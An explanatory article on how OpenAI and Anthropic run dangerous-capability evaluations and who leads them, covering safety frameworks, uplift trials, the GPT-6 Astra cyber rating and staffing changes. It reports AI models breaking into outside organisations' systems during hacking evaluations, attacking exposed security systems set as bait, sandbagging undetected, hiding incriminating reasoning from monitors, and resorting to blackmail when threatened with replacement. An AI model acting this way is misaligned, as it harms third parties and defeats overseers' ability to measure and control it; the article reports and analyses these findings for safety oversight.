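# Heads of dangerous-capability assessment at frontier AI companies

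## What the head of a capability-assessment team does

Several frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ a team to find out whether a new model could give serious help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or speed up AI research beyond human control. The team mainly uses dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The consequences of a test result depend on the company's frontier safety policy, its published rules linking what a model can do to the protections it must have. The best-known policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

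The head of the team chooses which threats to test for, judges what the results mean and advises on protections. When OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025, it wanted one person to be responsible for evaluations, threat models and protective measures. That person would lead a small team and enjoy making "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty". The job, as advertised, included making sure that test results informed launch decisions, but other people would make those decisions.

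### From a threat to a release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful model to follow, because the company published its reasoning along the way.

The work begins before there is anything to test, with a threat model that describes who might do harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help them. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company did this for biology. Outside experts worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger, since an attacker needs many correct ones in a row. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether a model helps at each. It applies the whole procedure only to harms that would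 kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each threat model has capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. OpenAI has two for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

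The team then tests the model. Some tests are automated and need few enough resources to run on every model, and a score set in advance signals that the model may have crossed a threshold. Others take weeks and may involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or a red team, a group that acts as an attacker would. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools, because a real attacker may find a way round the refusals. Anthropic's biosecurity experts worked in a similar way in 2023, spending more than 150 hours with a model through a private interface that lacked the public version's monitoring. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model after its release.

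Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score on a public test can come from memory, so OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 7 August, with testing unfinished, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that Astra reached that level.

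Under the framework, a Critical finding in cybersecurity halts further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards to limit harm from the model. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and moved the rest into more isolated environments. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because about one in twelve still got through, OpenAI added filters, limited the strongest hacking functions to selected users, and set other AI systems to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

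OpenAI's rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define that with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, made this its main complaint about the safeguards sections, arguing that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". Companies can measure the strength of a particular safeguard, but someone still has to decide how many jailbreaks are too many. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the system met the goal of at least matching the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks.

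A capability team has to guess how dangerous a model is before testing it, because the test itself can do harm. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety.

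### A worked uplift trial

The most direct evidence about biological threats comes from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risky task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without a model's help. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a team gives 60 biology graduates a harmless laboratory problem that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The team randomly assigns 30 of them to use only the internet and 30 to use both the internet and the model, with its refusals removed. Graders mark the work without knowing which group each person was in. Six people succeed in the internet group (20%) and twelve in the model group (40%), so the uplift is 20 percentage points. Before the trial, the team had agreed to treat an uplift of 25 points as the sign that the model had reached its threshold.

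Twenty is less than 25, and a hurried reader might stop there. With groups this small, though, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.23,

or 23 points either way. The data fit a model that gives no help at all, and they also fit one that adds 43 points. Recruiting four times as many people would halve the margin. If the success rates stayed the same, the range would then run from about 9 points to 31, and the threshold would still lie inside it.

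So the head has to account for factors the trial did not measure. The volunteers had perhaps a day with the model, while a determined attacker would have months, so the true uplift may be larger. On the other hand, the stand-in task left out obtaining dangerous materials and avoiding the police, and a model may help little with either. The choice of control group also matters, because OpenAI defines its High biological threshold by the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. A control group using a 2026 search engine with built-in AI answers would make the uplift look smaller than it would against that 2021 baseline.

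The head could report that the model falls below the threshold, ask for a bigger trial while the product team waits, or advise the company to act as if the model had crossed it. OpenAI has taken the last course more than once. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Such caution can inconvenience users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

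The evidence is even less firm for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automating such research, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. In November the company announced that it had met the current version of the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared that announcement with the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected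 of future models, which no test of Mythos could have settled.

### Ability, inclination and everyday misuse

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. Alignment research studies what the model tends to do. OpenAI defines alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. A model can be dangerously capable and still behave well. Astra was OpenAI's most dangerous model at hacking and, on the company's own tests, its best behaved. In one test, OpenAI's researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra took it in none.

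A capability team cannot ignore alignment, however, because a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, makes the measurement unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. This finding concerns what Astra can do when instructed, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the finding weakens any argument based on a low score. In such cases, OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities.

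Everyday product safety deals with smaller and far more common harms than capability assessment does. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) is a typical example, with rules on networks of fake accounts, election content, and the use of Claude in health and finance. The boundary between the two can shift. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and left it to its product rules. A year later the company brought manipulation back as a risk category in the document it wrote for regulators, which sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

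### Who measures, recommends, approves and oversees

Job titles tend not to distinguish between four kinds of work: measuring a capability, recommending safeguards, approving a release, and overseeing the whole process from the board. The table shows who does each under the companies' policies. The Google DeepMind column is based on the 2025 editions of its framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
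|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Capability evaluators, who report to the Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | In-house evaluators |
| Recommending | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; the draft and staff comments go to the approvers | The staff who write the safety case |
| Approving | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
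| Overseeing | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No board role set out |

At OpenAI, advice is separate from decision, and the advisers have little power. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews capability findings and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's word. A head of Preparedness who thinks a model is too dangerous must therefore convince the group, and the group must convince the CEO. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the CEO's decision and demand reports on it, and the board can reverse it. These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI applied the framework to Astra and has said it will revise the framework.

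Anthropic gives more power to one employee. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions together with the CEO. The officer also oversees and interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and hears complaints about breaches, although staff can take a complaint to someone else. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. But as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes, the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies on the argument that rival models already pose much of the same risk. The trust can also demand an outside review.

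That exception matters because Anthropic no longer promises to hold its own risk to a fixed level whatever its competitors do. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The same correct, undisputed finding from a capability team can therefore lead to different decisions in different years. Either company can also stop before a model reaches a threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the pause.

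Unlike Anthropic's policy, which names officers, Google DeepMind's names councils. A model that reaches one of the policy's thresholds can go on general release only after a governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. The February 2025 edition lists the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the possible bodies. An outsider cannot tell from that wording which person would have to refuse approval.

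The head of capability assessment is whoever leads the measuring, whatever their title. At Anthropic, that description fits Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team better than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI it fits the successive heads of Preparedness. Some companies name nobody in this role. The head at OpenAI became harder to identify in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain's title covers much more than capability assessment, and the statement did not name the three leaders.

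## OpenAI's Preparedness heads from 2023 to 2026

Three people have run OpenAI's Preparedness team since the company announced it in October 2023. None of them held the job for a full year, and the team had no head for about ten months.

| Head | In post | Reason for the change | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI reassigned him; its CEO, Sam Altman, cited an important research project | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI, later a venture outside it |
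| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | By his own account, he wanted to get back to hands-on work | "Intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| Vacant | About March 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI spread the work across several teams | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 to about July 2026 | A reorganisation whose extent OpenAI disputes | Work at OpenAI on AI that helps to build better AI |

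### Madry and the first team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team two months before it published the first Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023) listed nuclear threats among the dangers the team would address. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (techyes, 2023), in December 2023 the company gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on keeping AI that surpasses human intelligence in line with human aims, and Preparedness on assessing the models for danger. OpenAI's critics now want it to return to something close to this early arrangement.

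Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the Preparedness team. His biography on a Princeton University website described the team's task as "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against catastrophic risks" from frontier models. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, he was a member alongside Altman and several directors. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

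In July 2024 OpenAI took the team away from him and moved him to research on AI reasoning. The Information, which broke the story, reported that the company had promised staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement told the outlet that the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. The move came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. That timing is little evidence of OpenAI's motive.

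Altman replied on X that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. He wrote that Madry's successors were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. OpenAI also told CNBC that Madry would continue to work on core AI safety. The company had nonetheless replaced the head of its catastrophic-risk team without announcing it. Descriptions of Madry's new job differ, so it is unclear whether the move was a promotion or a demotion.

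Madry has since left OpenAI. According to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, an undated summary of a report in The Verge, he announced that he was starting a venture on the economic implications of AI. AI Prompt Packs' *Aleksander Madry Leaves OpenAI to Focus on AI's Economic Impact* adds that the venture will cover labour markets. The date of his departure is uncertain. Both summaries place his 2024 reassignment "last summer", which would mean he left no later than mid-2025. But Rogelberg (2025), describing his career that December in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, mentioned the reassignment but not a departure. The news was public by early June 2026. AIChief's summary mentions no complaint from him about safety at OpenAI.

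### Quiñonero Candela and the vacancy

Altman handed the team to two executives. Quiñonero Candela became Head of Preparedness, while Lilian Weng oversaw safety more broadly as head of safety systems. Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who had graduated from Harvard four years earlier, managed much of the daily work. Weng left OpenAI that November, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her.

Quiñonero Candela stepped down around late March 2025, but the public learned of it only when he posted on LinkedIn in mid-April. "I'm an intern!" he wrote, adding that he had moved into management in 2009 and had grown "more and more disconnected from code". He had joined a team working on healthcare uses of AI. The announcement was about his career and did not mention catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show whether he stepped down in protest or was content with the company's safety work.

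An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the second edition of the Preparedness Framework, which came out the day after his post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". As an example, Adler cited an earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in a risky field such as bioengineering. These tests matter because a determined attacker could give a model the same training, and it may then do things the ordinary version cannot.

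OpenAI did not replace him. The spokesperson said that teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. According to the spokesperson, she was in charge of all decisions about which safeguards an evaluation result required. Her formal role gave her more influence over how results were used than over how they were produced.

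OpenAI's record in those months is mixed. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the spokesperson called not "very fair". A former employee told Obsolete that, even from the inside, it was hard to work out which safety promises OpenAI had made, who was responsible for them and whether anyone had kept them. But a similar lapse had occurred earlier in 2025, while Quiñonero Candela was still in the post, when OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the safety report on it. In June 2025, while the post was empty, the company recognised that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and set out stronger safeguards before they reached it.

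By December OpenAI wanted a single head again and offered $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman wrote on X that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". He said models were "starting to present some real challenges", and he asked for someone who could help defenders use AI for cybersecurity without giving attackers the same abilities. He also mentioned biological capabilities and the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

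Scandinaro took the job in February 2026 after working on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would make changes across the company. In his post, Scandinaro wrote more bluntly about the danger than his predecessors had when they changed jobs. He acknowledged the technology's benefits but warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and added, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" That same month, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

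### The summer of 2026

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company while the Preparedness team and its head were still in place. Several senior safety staff also left around this time. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of the Mission Alignment team, resigned. Four days later, Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reported that Heidecke was leaving too. His job had included the preparedness evaluations, so his exit directly affected capability testing. Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. She had already handed over the chair of the Safety Advisory Group if OpenAI had kept to its one-year terms.

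Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation. Wired obtained a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her. Chen explained that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a Head of Preparedness.

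In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, and the newspaper did not withdraw it. TNW, which reported both accounts, pointed out that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change, and the testing continued.

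The disagreement is largely about what counts as a team. OpenAI can fairly say that it still has people doing the work, but its statement is little evidence that it still has a unit with its own head who sees all the risks together. In the statement, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", with no "interim", and did not mention a Head of Preparedness. The single job that OpenAI advertised in December either no longer exists or has become part of Jain's much larger one.

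Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. TNW reported that he now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI has not said whether he is the unnamed leader for AI self-improvement mentioned in its statement. His new subject is narrower than his old one but still significant. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, AI agents were doing three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called AI an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown.

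### Who assessed Astra

About a week after the team's reported closure, OpenAI had to decide how to rate Astra's hacking ability, the largest capability decision in the company's history. It rated the ability Critical, the first time it had given that rating in any category.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the work to internal experts and two outside testers, Irregular for cybersecurity and the nonprofit SecureBio for biology. In the tests most relevant to the Critical definition, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections.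 They asked it to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on performance against hardened targets, the rating relied mainly on the company's own experts. OpenAI chose Critical, which brought more restrictions, although someone who wanted to release Astra quickly could have used Irregular's findings to argue for the lower rating. That argument would have been stronger because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the experts had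 described attacks on two.

OpenAI's other ratings for Astra also involved judgment. In biology, Astra passed the warning score on three of the four tests for the High threshold, although OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. Astra got the highest score SecureBio has recorded on a test of practical virology, but its score on another SecureBio test was barely different from Sol's. Astra did not reach the warning score on any of the four tests for the Critical threshold in biology.

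OpenAI judged Astra to be below High in self-improvement, Scandinaro's new field. The model fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days. That was under the warning score, even though agents were by then doing most of the work described in Kahn's report.

OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision and the CEO or a delegate makes it, but this identifies only the roles involved, and several of the people associated with them had just left.

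### Should the evaluators be separate?

Chen defended the new structure in a statement, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". When release cycles are short, evaluators who first see a finished model have little time to test it and almost none to get it changed, whereas those who work alongside the developers can spot a dangerous ability during training. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made a similar case in August, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cited the Financial Times. He promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, takes the same approach, with containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring before internal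 use, and protections against misuse at release. TNW added, in OpenAI's favour, that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

Critics worry that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* traced the chain of command from the safety teams through Glaese to Chen. An evaluator who wants to hold back a model must now persuade people whose main job is to produce models. Chen gave faster releases as a reason for integration, but critics see them as the pressure that evaluators need protection from. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, had warned when he resigned in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According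 to The Next Web, he made much the same charge to the Financial Times in August 2026.

Dividing the work by subject is also a problem because some dangers involve more than one subject. Astra was better than Sol at hacking and also better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Each finding makes the other more worrying, so someone has to be responsible for considering them together.

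OpenAI's history only partly supports the critics. The separate team never had a veto. The company could reassign the team's head within a week, as it did with Madry, and the team did not prevent July's failure. Astra supports the case for integration, since the new structure produced a strict rating and a delayed release. But it was in one respect an easy case, because the company had just suffered a public embarrassment and its experts had watched the model break into a current browser. Evaluators inside research would face a much harder test of their ability to resist pressure if a result were borderline, a rival had already matched the model, and OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public.

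The critics have a stronger argument about accountability. When OpenAI had a separate team, outsiders knew whom to ask about a bad decision. Now they cannot tell who judged Astra's hacking ability, and that person could leave without outsiders noticing.

In October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned and written in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which leaves the measurement of dangerous capabilities to OpenAI's staff and testers such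 as Irregular. By early December there was no public sign of a new Head of Preparedness.

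## Logan Graham and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham took charge of capability testing at Anthropic as head of its Frontier Red Team in November 2022, before OpenAI had a Preparedness team. He still led the team when he gave a television interview in July 2026.

Graham studied economics in Canada and then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, where he wrote a doctorate on machine learning and causality. From July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser at 10 Downing Street. According to the CV he submitted for a House of Representatives hearing in December 2025, he was the prime minister's lead adviser on AI, wrote the UK's National AI Strategy and oversaw its Biosecurity Strategy. He joined Anthropic four months after leaving Downing Street.

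In his CV, Graham describes his job at Anthropic as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, and Graham lists research on capabilities alongside his work on national security risks, so the word "enhancing" is less surprising than it may seem for a head of safety testing.

By 2025 he had built a team of about 15 researchers, supported by dozens of outside contractors. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) lists a bioengineering expert and three physicists among them. Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in engineering, presented the team's hacking research at the DEF CON convention in August 2025. Graham told Goldman that his team protects society from Anthropic's own models, unlike an ordinary red team, which protects a company from attackers.

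Graham's team belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. The team's duties included publicising its findings.

### Who runs the tests and who approves the results

In 2025 the Frontier Red Team ran thousands of tests in high-risk fields, and the results could trigger stricter protections under the Responsible Scaling Policy. By late 2026 the work appears to have been spread more widely. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. A year earlier, Anthropic's blog for the team had also listed biosecurity. Biological weapons could come under national security, so the new wording does not prove that the team stopped working on biology.

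At least two other groups produce evidence that bears on the policy. One, described on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of situations. The other is Anthropic's "AI R&D Intel team". The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier models, interviewed a member of that team when assessing how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Graham therefore probably doesn't lead all of Anthropic's testing, though he leads the best-known part.

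Graham has never been the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions together with the CEO. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that some evaluations had run three days late, which it thought had posed minimal risk. Kaplan was the officer during the two biggest decisions of 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), McCandlish was the officer again by November 2026.

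### The ten-day delay

In February 2025, five members of the red team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that a version of Claude due for release could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five went back to a hotel room, turned a bed on its side to use as a desk and spent hours on the data without reaching a firm answer. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. Graham's comment was "It was a fun and interesting day." TIME told the story in a cover article, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised.

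The account probably comes from inside the company. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes three days at Anthropic's headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews with its executives and researchers.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes what was probably the same trial, though it does not mention a delay. Two sets of participants, one of Anthropic employees and one from an outside company, Sepal AI, worked on a written exercise about acquiring a biological weapon and planning its use. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model. The groups with Claude seemed to do better.

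It was hard to say how much that meant, partly because the groups were small and used different models. The outsiders had two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one trained to be helpful and less likely to refuse. The employees had either a third preview or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A gap between the groups could therefore have come from the people, the model or chance.

The scores were also an imperfect guide to danger, because a model can raise the average score without producing a usable plan. Even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made a real attack fail. Some specialists who questioned the model directly saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work, while others thought its plans had too many critical failures to succeed.

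The public accounts do not explain what settled the matter during those ten days. In March, Anthropic judged overall that its models could not "reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through key practical steps. The company also drew on tests by American and British government institutes when it chose the model's safety level. It seems to have given the fatal mistakes more weight than the difference in scores. That is reasonable if the worry is a complete beginner, but someone with laboratory training might notice and correct the mistakes.

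The team's doubts delayed a commercial launch by ten days, something OpenAI's critics say a safety team inside a research division would struggle to do. But the delay was short, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have handled a doubt that lasted for months.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In the March report, Anthropic also said it expected its models to get closer to the threshold for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, and was investing to have those protections ready in time. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 as the first model at that level. Goldman credits the red team's assessments with leading the company to choose that level.

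The new level required stronger security against theft of the model's files, along with safeguards to block answers that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Goldman describes it as the level for models that give significantly more help with such weapons than search engines and other existing resources do. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 gave that much help when it applied the protections, and it called the move a "precautionary and provisional action".

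The team had found that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. The threshold was close enough that waiting for proof would have been risky. Graham also worked on the safeguards, co-writing the paper on constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks.

In February Anthropic had released the model under its existing protections after an uncertain result. When it was uncertain again in May, it added stronger protections. The later model was more capable, but the company had also spent the months between preparing, which made it much easier to be cautious. Without that early warning, Anthropic might have had to choose in May between a long delay and a release with weaker protections.

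### From early warnings to Mythos

In March 2025 the team saw "early warning" signs in biology and hacking, but judged that current models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. It could not carry out an attack by itself on simulated networks of around 50 computers, but with a set of tools built by researchers, it could carry out one that resembled a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

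That summer, Claude often finished in the top quarter of hacking competitions designed for people, though it trailed the best teams on the hardest problems. Graham told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled", meaning he expected models to keep getting better. He was optimistic about the future but warned that "we can't just go there blindly". In December he made this case as a witness at the House hearing.

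By spring 2026 Graham was dealing with the danger he had predicted. Anthropic later recounted that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair systems before attackers had similar tools. In Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, published that July, Graham said Anthropic had first seen a model in April that could attack weaknesses in someone's computer or phone to steal money or information. He called Glasswing "a major success".

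He had also begun to worry about what a model might do by itself, as well as what criminals might do with one. Asked about an experiment from the previous year, in which models threatened with replacement turned to blackmail, he said it pointed to capabilities "just now becoming real". He added that models sometimes did "weird things" in real companies. A week later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

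Graham's proposed remedy also changed. In 2025 the team had stressed Anthropic's own thresholds and voluntary work with governments, and had argued that its testing helped the company "move faster, not slower". In the 2026 interview he wanted the whole industry to agree with government on standards for testing models before release. He said that faster progress called for more safeguards and more careful release procedures. He told TIME more bluntly that there were "no groups of adults" already in charge.

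### Do the warnings serve the company?

Some critics think Anthropic issues warnings like these because they help the company. In July 2026, a technology insider featured in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called them hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had earlier accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to obtain rules that would hurt rivals. Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie".

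Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, made a milder version of the criticism. She told Goldman that putting the team under the policy division probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that it also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

The critics are right on that point. When Anthropic explained its donations to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI policy, it used the Mythos discoveries as an argument for the policies it wanted. It said the money could not go towards electing candidates. Clark has also been open about the commercial side, saying that placing the team in his division was "very intentional" and that he expected its work to lead to a much larger market for AI, though the main purpose was to learn about safety.

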